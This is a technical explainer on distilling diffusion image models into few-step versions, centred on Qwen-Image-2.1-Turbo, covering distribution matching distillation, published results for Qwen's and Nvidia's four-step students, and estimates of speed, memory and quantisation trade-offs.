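The first bracket is the ordinary comparison between student and teacher, and it shrinks to zero as their distributions converge. The second bracket, which has no term for the student's distribution, pushes every image further towards the prompt, three times as strongly at w = 4 as at w = 2. The student settles where the two terms balance. The Decoupled-DMD paper, which proposes a variant of the method, argues that the guidance term is mainly responsible for turning a many-step model into a few-step one, while the matching term mainly keeps the training stable and the images free of artefacts. If so, the name "distribution matching" is slightly misleading.

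The drawback is that the guidance strength becomes fixed in the weights, so a user cannot lower it for a looser interpretation of the prompt. Negative prompts also stop working in the usual way, because they act through the second pass. The *ERNIE-Image-Turbo* page from the Chinese company Baidu recommends a guidance scale of 1.0 (off) for that eight-step model.

Turbo's case may be simpler. If Qwen used the base model as the teacher with guidance off, as it is in Unsloth's Diffusers settings, there was no guidance to build into Turbo.

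### What DMD2 changed

In addition to the score difference, the original DMD used images generated by the teacher to train the student. Yin and colleagues had the teacher generate a large set of images by its full many-step procedure, stored each with its starting noise, and penalised the student when its output from the same noise differed. This stabilised training but took a lot of computation. With a 40-step teacher and no guidance, generating a million such pairs would take 40 million forward passes before distillation began. It also tied the student to the teacher's individual images, which distribution matching was meant to avoid.

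Their improved version, DMD2, drops the stored pairs. Removing them made training unstable, and the researchers traced this to the second score network, which wasn't keeping up with the student. They restored stability by updating that network five times for each update of the student.

They also added a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the student's images from real ones. A student trained only on the teacher's score inherits the teacher's errors. The discriminator lets the student learn from real images too, so it can in principle become better than its teacher in some respects.

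The remaining changes concern students that take several steps. Such a student makes a rough finished image, the software adds noise to bring it back to the next level in the schedule, and the student tries again from there:

x_s = (1 − s)·x̂ + s·(new noise)

Euler's method can be written in the same form, except that it reuses the noise implied by the network's prediction instead of drawing new noise. Diffusers has a setting for drawing new noise, called "stochastic sampling", and the Qwen-Image-Lightning code turns it off.

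In use, each step after the first receives the student's own output from the previous step, including any flaws. If these later steps were trained on real images with noise added, the student would get no practice correcting those flaws. DMD2 therefore runs the student through its earlier steps during training, so that each later step trains on the kind of input it will receive in use.

Nvidia made its four-step version of Qwen-Image this way. Hugging Face's *Qwen Image Flash* page, a copy of Nvidia's description, reports that the DMD2 training used part of a dataset of one million English prompts with matching images, processed at 1024 × 1024 pixels. According to ComfyUI Wiki, the new weights replace only the denoising network, so the encoder and VAE are still those of the original model.

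### Consistency distillation and adversarial distillation

Consistency distillation, which builds on work that Yang Song and colleagues published in 2023, trains the student on the teacher's individual paths. The student learns a function f(x_t, t) that jumps from any point on a path directly to its end. All points on a path share the same end, so f(x_t, t) should equal f(x_s, s) for any two of them. In the one-number example, the path from 0.5 passes through 0.38, 0.31 and 0.42, and the student should return +1 from each. During training, the teacher moves a noisy image one short step to a lower noise level, and the student is penalised if its answers for the two points differ. At zero noise the correct answer is the input itself, and training gradually spreads correct answers from there to higher noise levels. The method needs no second score network, but errors spread in the same way.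 In the example, neighbouring starting values near zero must also lead to opposite answers, which a smooth network can only approximate. Wu and colleagues object that copying a teacher point by point can reproduce the errors of its step-by-step calculation and restrict the student more than necessary. The same objection applies to progressive distillation, an older method in which each student learns to cover two of its teacher's steps in one and then becomes the next teacher, reducing 32 steps to 16 and then 8.

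Adversarial distillation trains the student without paths, using a discriminator like the one in DMD2. The discriminator's output D is its estimate of the probability that an image is real, and the student trains to raise D for its own images. Axel Sauer and colleagues combined this with a teacher's guidance in 2024 and got usable pictures in one to four steps. Because real photographs are sharp, discriminators are good at detecting blur, so training against one counteracts the averaging that spoils long steps. The method is mathematically close to DMD. With equal numbers of real and student images, an ideal discriminator has D/(1 − D) = p_real/p_stu, so an image that is three times as likely among real photographs as among the student's images gets D = 0.75. The slope of the logarithm of that ratio is s_real − s_stu, the same kind of score difference that DMD calculates from two denoising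 networks. A discriminator has to learn the ratio from examples while the student keeps changing. If it becomes too good too early, the student gets little useful direction, and if the student finds a few images that reliably pass as real, it may produce little else.

Developers can combine these methods, as DMD2 does, so one technique's name seldom fully describes a finished model. Baidu says it trained ERNIE-Image-Turbo with both DMD and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images and training favours those with higher ratings.

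### What Qwen has disclosed about Turbo

Qwen has not disclosed how it trained Turbo. The platform announcement that 杨 reported gives the architecture, step count and resolution, but no training method, teacher model or dataset. Qwen does not appear to have published a training report either.

According to gen-ai.news, Turbo owes its speed to step distillation, which the site describes as compressing the teacher's "iterative denoising trajectory". Taken literally, that wording fits consistency or progressive distillation better than DMD, but it reads like a general definition and is weak evidence of which method Qwen chose. It is fairly safe to infer that Qwen used some form of distillation, because the architecture is unchanged and an ordinary model does poorly at eight steps.

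DMD is a plausible candidate. Qwen's image group had used it on the previous 7-billion-parameter model a few months earlier, and Baidu used it for an eight-step model. Another Alibaba team used a variant, Decoupled-DMD, for Z-Image-Turbo, a version of a 6-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Z-Image* page lists Z-Image-Turbo at eight forward passes. But Qwen's earlier student models took four steps, while Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo takes eight. Qwen may have used a different method, or used DMD with more steps to improve quality or editing.

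The teacher's identity is just as uncertain. It could have been the public base model, a further-trained version of it, or more than one model. Users could look for indirect evidence by running the base model and Turbo from the same seeds. A close match in pose and small details would favour a method that follows the teacher's individual paths, but it would not settle the question, because a DMD student starts as a copy of its teacher and may keep many of the same layouts.

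## What has the Qwen team reported about its earlier few-step models?

Qwen has published two accounts of how it distilled Qwen-Image-2.0, the 7-billion-parameter model that preceded version 2.1, into a student model that needs four forward passes. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* of May 2026 outlines the method and shows sample images. The Qwen-Image-Flash paper by Wu and colleagues, published in June, adds experiments and scores. Both describe using distribution matching distillation (DMD).

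### The four-step student in the Qwen-Image-2.0 report

The team wanted a student model that could handle portraits, landscapes and written text in very few passes. It chose DMD because the method had proved stable and worked on quite different image models, such as Stable Diffusion. Most earlier research had tested distillation on ImageNet, where a model receives a category such as "goldfish" rather than a written prompt, so there was little evidence about text-to-image generation or editing.

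In Qwen's version, training can correct either the student's final image or the clean image it predicts partway through its four steps, so each step can get its own training signal. The team chooses in advance the distribution of noise levels at which the student and teacher are compared. The report's example is a logit-normal distribution, which draws a number z from a bell curve and converts it to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a standard bell curve, half of the noise levels fall between 0.34 and 0.66, so few comparisons use images that are almost clean or almost pure noise.

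The teacher was Qwen-Image-2.0-Base, the model before reinforcement learning. The team also had a more polished version, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, made by training the Base model with reinforcement learning on ratings from five reward models. Three rated new images for beauty, match with the prompt and portrait quality. The other two rated edits for following the instruction and leaving everything else unchanged.

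The only evidence of how well the student, Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation, performs is one figure that compares its pictures with those of Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. The student made its pictures in four passes, while Qwen-Image-2.0-RL took 40 steps. The team judged the two sets comparable in visual quality, composition and match with the prompt, but gave no scores. The caption mentions portraits, landscapes and natural scenes but not editing or text rendering, although text was one of the abilities the team had set out to keep.

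The caption also identifies the 40-step model as the teacher, but the main text identifies Qwen-Image-2.0-Base. If the main text is right, the figure compares the student with a better model than its teacher, which makes the resemblance more impressive. Still, the figure contains only a few selected pictures, so it can't show how often the student fails.

The report lists an Elo score of 1168 for Qwen-Image-2.0 on LMArena, where people choose between images from anonymous models. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* identifies the rated entry as the Pro version. Neither account links the score to the four-step student.

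### What Wu and colleagues varied and how they measured it

Wu and colleagues kept DMD as their framework and varied the training data, the teachers and the mix of generation and editing tasks. They thought researchers had concentrated on inventing new training objectives and paid too little attention to these practical choices.

The Qwen team built two tests. T2I-Bench covers text-to-image generation in three groups: landscapes, portraits and images with a lot of text. Editing-Bench has 1,500 edits, 250 in each of six categories. Two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, scored the results, rating edits from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) with separate instructions for each category. A serious mistake in the wording of a sign or the identity of a person was supposed to cap the score, however attractive the picture.

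AI judges make it practical to score thousands of images, but their ratings are only a substitute for human opinion. GPT 5.5 also usually gives higher scores than the other judge. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same judge than as absolute measures of quality.

Wu and colleagues found that text-to-image distillation was highly sensitive to the composition of the training dataset. One likely reason is that the student is corrected on images it generates from the dataset's prompts. If most of those prompts describe portraits, the student gets little training on posters.

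### Combining a general teacher with a specialised one

Qwen-Image-2.0-Task-Specialized scored higher than Qwen-Image-2.0-Base in all three groups of T2I-Bench. But when the researchers used the specialised model as the only teacher, the student's images got steadily worse during training, and their layouts became increasingly distorted.

A possible reason is that DMD computes the teacher's score, the direction towards more probable images, by assuming that the network was trained with flow matching. Reinforcement learning changes the network to earn higher rewards, so its predictions may no longer give accurate scores. The specialised teacher may well have been trained with reinforcement learning, since Wu and colleagues list Qwen-Image-2.0-RL as one of the student's teachers in their results on a public editing benchmark.

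Their solution was to combine the teachers. In place of a single teacher's score, the student learns from a weighted average:

s_teachers = λ_0·s_0 + λ_1·s_1 + … + λ_M·s_M, where the weights λ add up to 1

Here s_0 is the score from the general teacher, Qwen-Image-2.0-Base, and the other scores come from specialised teachers. If the general teacher's score for one number in the latent is 2, with a weight of 0.8, and a specialised teacher's score is 6, with a weight of 0.2, the combined score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8.

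Averaging the teachers' scores favours images that are plausible under both teachers more strongly than training on a mixture of their images would. Scores are slopes of log-probabilities, so averaging two of them amounts to multiplying the two probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If both weights are 0.5, an image with a probability of 0.4 under one teacher and 0.1 under the other gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, while an image with 0.25 under both gets 0.25. (These results still need rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1.) An equal mixture would give both images 0.25. With averaged scores, a very low probability under either teacher nearly rules out an image.

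The weights can change with the prompt and the step. Qwen-Image-2.0-Base has most of the influence in the early steps, and the specialised teachers contribute selectively. If these are the student's own denoising steps, as the notation suggests, the general teacher guides the student while the layout emerges. The layout had gone wrong under the specialised teacher alone.

With this method, the student's quality and layouts stayed stable throughout training. The table gives the scores on T2I-Bench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating first and GPT 5.5's second.

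| Model | Passes | Landscapes | Portraits | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Base | 80 | 3.52 / 4.24 | 3.64 / 4.30 | 3.08 / 3.73 | 3.41 / 4.09 |
| Specialised teacher | 80 | 3.98 / 4.34 | 3.82 / 4.47 | 3.41 / 3.88 | 3.74 / 4.26 |
| Four-pass student | 4 | 3.88 / 4.30 | 3.81 / 4.41 | 3.00 / 3.75 | 3.56 / 4.15 |

The 80 passes are probably 40 steps with classifier-free guidance. The student runs the network a twentieth as many times as its teachers, but both judges gave it a higher average score than Qwen-Image-2.0-Base.

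The improvement is uneven. By Gemini's scores, the student gained 78% of the specialised teacher's advantage over the Base model in landscapes and 94% in portraits, but was slightly worse than the Base model in text. By GPT's scores, it was slightly better than the Base model in text, but still well short of the specialised teacher. This weakness is less visible in the average because landscapes and portraits make up two-thirds of it.

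The researchers also tried to fix the layouts by adding a flow-matching loss at the student's first step, an idea from DP-DMD, a variant of the method designed to keep the student's images varied. The layouts became steadier, but visual quality fell slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra loss reduced the specialised teacher's influence on the student.

### Training one student to generate and edit

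Since DMD works the same way for generation and editing, one student model can learn both, and the developer mainly has to decide how often to train it on each task.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained students on generation and editing data mixed in ratios of 9:1, 7:3 and 5:5. They kept the total amount of training and the optimisation procedure fixed, so more editing data meant less generation data. They also tested the earlier student, which had been distilled only on image generation, on editing.

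As before, each pair of scores gives Gemini's rating first and GPT's second.

| Training mixture (generation : editing) | Editing, average | Editing text | Changing style | Generation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 2.77 / 3.28 | 2.84 / 3.11 | 2.78 / 3.52 | 3.56 / 4.15 |
| 9:1 | 2.58 / 3.31 | 2.83 / 3.25 | 2.75 / 3.50 | 3.60 / 4.18 |
| 7:3 | 2.87 / 3.36 | 3.35 / 3.58 | 3.05 / 3.63 | 3.60 / 4.20 |
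| 5:5 | 2.97 / 3.41 | 3.18 / 3.13 | 3.68 / 3.92 | 3.65 / 4.16 |
| Specialised teacher, for comparison | 2.77 / 3.44 | 3.25 / 3.69 | 2.62 / 3.56 | 3.74 / 4.26 |

The student trained only on generation could already edit images, presumably because it started with the full model's abilities. Its average score from Gemini matched the specialised teacher's. But it was much worse at changing text inside an image, trailing the teacher by 0.41 points with Gemini and 0.58 with GPT.

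Training with a small share of editing examples was not reliably better than training with none. With the 9:1 mixture, Gemini's average fell from 2.77 to 2.58, while GPT's rose from 3.28 to 3.31. Wu and colleagues think that editing examples were too rare in this mixture to give the student a consistent signal.

The Qwen team concluded that the balanced 5:5 mixture was best because it had the highest average among the students with both judges. But its advantage over the 7:3 mixture comes entirely from the style-change category. Without that category, both mixtures average 2.83 with Gemini and 3.30 with GPT. Both judges scored the 7:3 student higher on text editing, GPT by 0.45 points, so it would be the better choice for someone who mainly corrects posters and product labels.

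Some of the detailed results are also uncertain because the categories are small and the judges differ. For improving photo quality, Gemini scored the 7:3 student higher than the 5:5 student (2.80 to 2.25), while GPT scored it lower (2.87 to 3.06).

More surprisingly, all three mixtures slightly improved the student's average for generating images from text. Wu and colleagues suggest that editing teaches the student to connect words with particular parts of a picture, which also helps it follow prompts. But the gains were only 0.01 to 0.09 points, so it is safer to conclude that editing practice did not noticeably lower the average. This matters for a small model because developers might otherwise need to release separate students for generation and editing.

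Qwen had used a smaller share of editing data when it trained the full model. Its technical report gives a ratio of generation to editing data of 9:1 for the initial training and 7:3 for the later stages. The best ratio for teaching a model these abilities may therefore differ from the best ratio for preserving them when the number of steps is reduced.

### Public benchmarks and remaining failures

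Wu and colleagues also tested the finished model on two public benchmarks. On Qwen-Image-Bench, which rates generated images, the model scored 56.18, compared with 55.23 for Qwen-Image-2.0-Base and 57.84 for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. It beat the Base model in all five categories. It nearly matched the RL model at following prompts (58.84 against 59.28) but scored well below it in creative generation (59.23 against 64.94).

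GEditBench v2 has 1,200 editing requests covering 23 kinds of task, and GPT 5.5 picked the better result from each pair. The student's Elo rating was 1087, compared with 1081 for the Base model and 1112 for the RL model. Its six-point lead over the Base model is within the margin of error of about ten points. The RL model's 25-point lead over the student is probably real, but it is small. GPT 5.5 would be expected to prefer the RL model in about 54% of direct comparisons.

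On both benchmarks, the student scores between the two models that use more passes, which is consistent with the results on T2I-Bench. These scores don't prove that cutting the number of passes leaves quality intact. Qwen-Image-2.0-Base was trained without a specialised teacher, so the student's better training may have made up for a loss in quality from using fewer passes.

The student still has trouble with tiny text and with posters that combine dense writing, careful typography and a complicated layout. A small error in one stroke can change a character or make it unreadable, while a similar error in a patch of grass would go unnoticed.

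Students trained on both tasks also sometimes leave faint noise in images generated from text. It is most visible on white or plain backgrounds, which are common in product pictures and graphic design. In detailed scenes, it can look like texture and even make the picture seem more natural. Wu and colleagues suspect that four steps are sometimes too few to finish the denoising, but they noticed the problem after adding editing data, so the step count may not be the only cause.

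### Nvidia's model of the same name

Nvidia released its own Qwen-Image-Flash, the four-step version of the original 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image, on 23 July 2026. According to Nvidia's model card, it is intended only for generating images from text. Wu and colleagues' results for editing and for combining teachers therefore don't apply to it.

Nvidia took the prompts for its training dataset from a public collection of captions for AI-generated pictures. It discarded the pictures and used the original Qwen-Image, the teacher model, to generate a new one for each prompt. The dataset therefore had no real photographs that could have helped the student model surpass the teacher. The teacher ran with a guidance scale of 4.0 during distillation.

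On Qwen-Image-Bench, Nvidia's student model scored 47.08, about 4% below the original model's 49.07. Qwen-Image-Lightning, the few-step add-on for the same model, scored 46.98. On OneIG-Bench-EN, a set of 1,120 English prompts, the student scored 0.519, about 3% below the original's 0.533. Nvidia tested only 1024 × 1024-pixel images and did not evaluate Chinese prompts, an important gap because the original model was known for Chinese text.

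Nvidia's student scored 2 points below its teacher on Qwen-Image-Bench, while Qwen's student scored about 1 point above Qwen-Image-2.0-Base. Different source models and training data could explain part of the difference. Qwen's student was also trained with a stronger, specialised teacher, while Nvidia's learned only from the original model.

### Would eight steps restore some of the quality?

Any answer for Turbo is an inference, because it has a different source model and Qwen hasn't disclosed how it was trained. Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of the number of steps, so their results are only indirect evidence.

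The leftover noise is the best reason to expect some benefit. Nvidia's four-step schedule, with a shift of 3, ends with a jump from a noise level of 0.5 to 0. An eight-step schedule with the same shift would be:

1.0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.83, 0.75, 0.64, 0.50, 0.30, 0

An eight-step schedule keeps all the noise levels of the four-step schedule and adds one between each pair. The last step starts from a latent that is 30% noise instead of 50%, so the network's final prediction is based on more of the picture. That should help with plain backgrounds and fine strokes if the student was trained on those levels. Turbo's schedule may use a different shift.

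Research on another model also suggests that text is the hardest ability to keep when a model uses fewer steps. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a two-step version of Z-Image-Turbo that approached the eight-step original on nearly all measures. The gap between this version and a rival two-step method was especially clear in text quality. This suggests that, for many kinds of image, good training can recover most of the quality lost by using fewer steps.

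The T2I-Bench scores give another reason not to expect too much from Turbo's four additional steps. Qwen-Image-2.0-Base used 80 passes and scored about the same on text as the four-pass student, so more passes were not enough by themselves. The specialised teacher also used 80 passes but scored higher with both judges, so better training clearly helped. If Turbo renders small lettering better than the earlier students, the improvement could come from its source model, teacher or training data as easily as from the additional steps.

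Qwen may also have needed eight steps because its task was harder. 杨 reported that Turbo's shortened process covers both generation and editing at 2K resolution. A square 2K image has four times as many pixels as the images on which Nvidia trained and tested its student. Testing these explanations separately would require comparing four-step and eight-step students made from Qwen-Image-2.1 with the same teachers, data and amount of training. Qwen does not appear to have published such a comparison.

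## How much faster is it in practice?

Turbo takes a fifth as many denoising steps as the base model, but the user also waits for the encoder and the VAE, which take as long as before. The total time for one image is

T = F + N·c·s

Here F is the fixed time for encoding the request and decoding the picture, N is the number of steps, c is the number of forward passes per step (2 with classifier-free guidance, 1 without), and s is the number of seconds per pass.

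This example uses invented figures of 2 seconds for F and 0.5 seconds for s. Without guidance, the base model needs 2 + 40 × 1 × 0.5 = 22 seconds and Turbo needs 2 + 8 × 1 × 0.5 = 6 seconds. Turbo is therefore about 3.7 times as fast, although it takes one-fifth as many steps. If the base model uses guidance, it needs 42 seconds, and Turbo is 7 times as fast.

The table keeps the invented half-second pass and changes only the fixed time.

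| Fixed time F | Base model, no guidance | Base model, with guidance | Turbo, no guidance | Turbo's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 20.2 s | 40.2 s | 4.2 s | 4.8 or 9.6 times |
| 2 s | 22 s | 42 s | 6 s | 3.7 or 7.0 times |
| 10 s | 30 s | 50 s | 14 s | 2.1 or 3.6 times |

Without guidance, Turbo is less than five times as fast as the base model, though the speedup gets closer to five as the fixed time shrinks. When the base model uses guidance, the limit is ten times.

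An earlier distilled model got much of its speed from dropping guidance. The original Qwen-Image ran for 40 steps with guidance, which required two passes per step, or 80 in total. The *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model* runs for 15 steps without guidance, so it makes only 15 passes. Its developers put the speedup at about five times, although they cut the number of steps by a factor of only 2.7.

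Qwen-Image-2.1 probably doesn't use guidance by default. Unsloth's 40-step settings leave guidance off, and it describes the 40 steps as the Qwen and Diffusers baseline. But it also tells users to set the guidance scale to 1.0 "explicitly", which may mean that the software's default is different. In the pipeline for the first Qwen-Image, according to Hugging Face, guidance runs only if the user both raises the scale above 1 and supplies a negative prompt. If the newer pipeline follows the same rule, Qwen's sample code for Turbo runs without guidance, since it passes in only a prompt. The fairest starting point is therefore to compare 40 passes for Qwen-Image-2.1 with 8 for Turbo.

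### How much of the time is fixed?

On a single graphics card, the fixed part can be very small. Nvidia ran FLUX.1-dev, an older image model, for 28 steps on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, and found that the denoising network took 98% of the total time. Each step therefore took 3.5%, and everything else took 2%. With the same proportions, 40 steps would take 142% of the 28-step time and 8 steps would take 30%, so the 8-step run would be 4.7 times as fast as the 40-step run.

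Faster hardware can make the fixed part matter much more. Nvidia's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) covers a recent Black Forest Labs model that comes in a many-step Base version and a distilled one. Nvidia timed both versions on one B200, a data-centre GPU, and then on eight working together.

| FLUX 3 Image Klein | One B200 | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.90 s | 3.00 s |
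| Distilled | 2.73 s | 1.08 s |
| Advantage of the distilled version | 5.5 times | 2.8 times |

Nvidia also reported that eight GPUs made the denoising alone 6.01 times as fast for Base and 4.44 times as fast for the distilled version. That is enough to work out the fixed time, assuming that the extra GPUs sped up nothing else. If Base spends D seconds denoising on one GPU, then

F + D = 14.90 and F + D/6.01 = 3.00

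Subtracting one equation from the other gives a D of about 14.3 seconds, which leaves an F of about 0.6 seconds. The same calculation for the distilled version gives 2.1 seconds of denoising and the same 0.6 seconds of fixed time. The figures come from an AI-written summary at the top of Nvidia's post, so their consistency is reassuring.

For the distilled version, those 0.6 seconds are 22% of the wait on one GPU and 56% on eight. Once denoising takes less than half a second, shortening it further hardly helps, and speeding up the encoder or decoder would help more. The extra GPUs also sped up Base's denoising more than the distilled version's, probably because Base uses guidance. Its two passes per step are independent, so they can run at the same time on separate GPUs.

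These times are of little use for comparing Klein with Turbo, because the summary doesn't give their resolution or step count. But they suggest that someone with one ordinary graphics card will get closer to the full five-fold speedup than a company that splits each image across many GPUs.

Turbo's advantage should also be larger at 2K than in a quick test at 1024 pixels. A 2048 × 2048 image has four times as many pixels as a 1024 × 1024 one, so the VAE has about four times as much to decode. The denoising network has four times as many image tokens and sixteen times as many pairs of them to compare, so it takes more than four times as long. Reading the prompt takes the same time at either size. Prompt reading and decoding, which Turbo doesn't speed up, should therefore take a smaller share of the total time at 2K.

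### Edits with reference images

The formula needs another term for edits, because the KV cache lets Qwen-Image-2.1 process the reference images only once. If that takes P seconds,

T = F + P + N·c·s

Reducing the number of steps leaves P unchanged. The references also lengthen F and s, since they add images to encode and tokens to attend to.

In an invented example with ten reference images, F is 4 seconds. A pass over the references and the new image together takes 6 seconds, with 5.2 spent on the references and 0.8 on the new image. Neither model uses guidance.

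| Ten reference images | 40 steps | 8 steps | Advantage of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cache | 244 s | 52 s | 4.7 times |
| With a cache | 41.2 s | 15.6 s | 2.6 times |

By these figures, adding the cache to the 40-step model saves more time than moving to eight steps without it. Combining the two is fastest, but for this edit Turbo is less than three times as fast as the base model when both use the cache. With a single reference image, Turbo's advantage would be much closer to what it is for ordinary text prompts.

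### What has anyone measured?

No one appears to have published timings for Turbo on named hardware, or therefore a matched comparison with the base model. A good comparison would run both models on the same graphics card, with the same resolution, number format and software, and would state whether guidance was on.

Martindale (2026) reported in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Tom's Hardware) that the base model took less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090. That card has 24 GB of memory, but the encoder and the denoising network take up about 30 GB in BF16 (bfloat16). The run must therefore have used a compressed version or kept part of the model off the card, either of which could change the time.

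The formula turns this figure into a rough estimate for Turbo. If both models run without guidance,

T_Turbo = T_base/5 + 0.8·F

With a base time of 30 seconds, Turbo would take 6 seconds if F were negligible and 7.6 seconds if F were 2. Six to eight seconds is a reasonable estimate for that card, but it depends on whatever settings produced the original figure.

The closest measured comparison is the eight-step version of another model, MOSS-Image, which Home AI Bench found to be 4.5 times faster than the original on a 12 GB graphics card.

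Step counts are a poor guide to speed for models with different architectures. In *Image diffusion speeds*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user listed times for 1024 × 1024 images after compiling each model to optimise it for the hardware.

| Model | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 4 | 4.4 s |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 9 | 7.2 s |
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 8 | 11.2 s |
| SDXL 1.0 | 30 | 11.3 s |
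| Krea 2 Turbo | 8 | 39.3 s |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 50 | 61.0 s |

Krea 2 Turbo took 3.5 times as long as ERNIE-Image-Turbo with the same number of steps. It also took longer than SDXL did with 30 steps. Another user in *Image diffusion speeds* reported 15 to 17 seconds for Krea 2 Turbo at the same resolution, less than half the first user's time.

Software can account for a difference of that size. ComfyUI Wiki's *Diffusion Compiler Speeds Up Krea 2 Turbo on Consumer GPUs* (2026) reported a test that the developer of a new compiler ran on an RTX 3090 Ti. Krea 2 Turbo took 59.14 seconds from prompt to saved picture in ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, and 26.58 seconds with the compiler. Comparing Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo in a fast program with its base model in a slow one could therefore make the gain from distillation look twice as large as it is.

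Some optimisations work much better on many-step models, which reduces Turbo's speed advantage. Step caching, for example, saves time by reusing results from an earlier step that are still approximately right. Nvidia used it to make FLUX 3 Image Klein Base 1.94 times as fast at 2048 × 2048, with only a slight change to the pictures. If it worked as well for Qwen-Image-2.1, Turbo's advantage would fall from about five times to about 2.6 times. Turbo itself would probably gain less, because the latent changes far more between steps when there are only eight.

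Another of Nvidia's methods runs 12 steps with full attention, then starts skipping some of the comparisons between tokens. It made Base's denoising and decoding 1.30 times as fast. Those settings wouldn't speed up an eight-step model, because it would finish before any comparisons were skipped.

### The first image takes longer

These calculations leave out the time it takes to load the model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image gets native support in ComfyUI* (2025) lists first-run and second-run times for the original 20-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090D with 24 GB of memory.

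| Format of the original Qwen-Image | File size | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 20.4 GB | 94 s | 71 s |
| BF16 | 40.9 GB | 295 s | 131 s |

The first image took 23 seconds longer in FP8 and 164 seconds longer in BF16, probably mostly because of loading. Turbo's files are as large as the base model's, so they should take as long to load. If loading took a minute, the times in the first example would rise from 22 and 6 seconds to 82 and 66, and Turbo would be only 1.2 times as fast. The eight steps save time on every image in a run of fifty, but someone who makes one image and closes the program will barely notice them.

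### Memory and compressed versions

Qwen's sample code for Turbo loads everything onto the graphics card. The BF16 weights take up roughly 30 GB, so they won't fit on a 24 GB card that way. They would fit on a 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090, but with little room left for the VAE and the calculations.

Quantisation reduces the requirement by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Turbo has the same architecture as the base model, so its quantised files should be about the same size. In the table, the 8-bit sizes for the denoising network come from Unsloth's files for the base model, and the other sizes are calculated from the number of parameters.

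| Format | Denoising network | Encoder, if it uses as many bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14 GB | 16 GB | 30 GB |
| INT8 | 7.26 GB | about 8 GB | about 15 GB |
| FP8 | 7.12 GB | about 8 GB | about 15 GB |
| 4-bit | about 4 GB | about 4.5 GB | about 8.5 GB |

Other developers have already released quantised versions of Turbo. *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, from the Hugging Face user abenzerps, offers it in FP8, NVFP4 (Nvidia's 4-bit format) and GGUF (a file format that several local programs can read), and for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. The encoder and the VAE are separate downloads, as with Unsloth's files.

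The encoder's memory use is easy to overlook when choosing a version. For a card with 12 to 16 GB, Unsloth suggests starting with a 4-bit GGUF file at 1024 × 1024 pixels. For a 24 GB card, it suggests either the same setup or an INT8 or FP8 file at 512 × 512. The smaller picture size makes sense if the encoder stays in BF16, because its 16 GB and the 7.26 GB of the INT8 file add up to about 23 GB, which nearly fills the card before any work begins. Unsloth gives its memory figures for the base model and calls them estimates, not tested minimums.

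Turbo's speed advantage also depends on what the software offloads. Moving only the encoder on and off the card for each image adds to the fixed time F, so the advantage shrinks. If the denoising network doesn't fit either, the software has to reload some of its layers for every pass. That raises s, which slows both models but moves the ratio closer to five. Turbo could therefore save a lot of waiting on a card with little memory.

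Quantisation may not make generation faster. ByteShape's *Qwen Image 2512 Humming*, the page for a compressed version of the 20-billion-parameter model, explains that memory speed matters less for image models than for chatbots. A chatbot reads all its active weights from memory to produce each token, so smaller weights speed it up. An image model reads its weights once per pass and applies them to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. ByteShape found that better-optimised software ran the model two to three times as fast as the GGUF version, at about half a second per step on an RTX 5090.

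There are two exceptions. If the smaller file fits on the card and the larger one doesn't, quantisation avoids the transfers. This probably explains why the original Qwen-Image took 71 seconds in FP8 and 131 in BF16, even on the second run. Some GPUs can also do the arithmetic directly in the smaller format. Nvidia found that FLUX 3 Image Klein ran up to 1.62 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16 for text prompts on a single B200, and up to 1.58 times as fast for edits.

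Compression also changes the pictures slightly. Unsloth measured the change in the base model's images with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look (0 means identical). The average was 0.064 for INT8 and 0.112 for FP8, and the worst cases were 0.167 and 0.329. The INT8 file is only 2% larger, so it is the better choice where the software supports both.

Turbo may be more sensitive to such approximations than these scores suggest. When Nvidia used a faster 8-bit version of attention in FLUX 3 Image Klein at 2048 × 2048, the Base and distilled versions both became 1.18 times as fast, but the approximation changed the distilled version's images more (LPIPS of 0.151, against 0.086 for Base). A model with few steps has fewer chances to correct a small early error. Nvidia tested a different model and compressed the attention calculation, not the stored weights, so Turbo's own files would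 need testing.

### The hosted version

According to 钛媒体, developers can use Alibaba's API instead of deploying the model themselves, which avoids the memory problem. The announcement didn't include a price or response time.

The formula covers only part of an API customer's wait, which also includes sending the request, waiting for a free GPU and downloading the picture. These delays add to the fixed time, and when the service is busy they can take longer than the generation itself. Eight steps should still lower Alibaba's computing cost per image, but the company may not pass the saving on to customers.

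## What does the reduction to eight steps cost in quality?

No one appears to have published a test of Turbo against the base model with the same prompts, seeds and image size, so any loss in quality is unmeasured. Turbo doesn't appear to have its own ranking in a public arena either. Other few-step models offer indirect evidence. Their individual pictures often look as good as or better than the slower originals' pictures, but the few-step models put the right colour on the right object less often. Most also produce less variety when a user repeats a prompt with new seeds.

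### Qwen's claims and sample images

Qwen has made few claims about Turbo's quality. The 2K resolution that 杨 reported is a measure of image size, and the promises about faces, lettering and texture in edits refer to Qwen-Image-2.1 rather than Turbo. gen-ai.news left open how Turbo compares with the 40-step model across varied prompts and edits.

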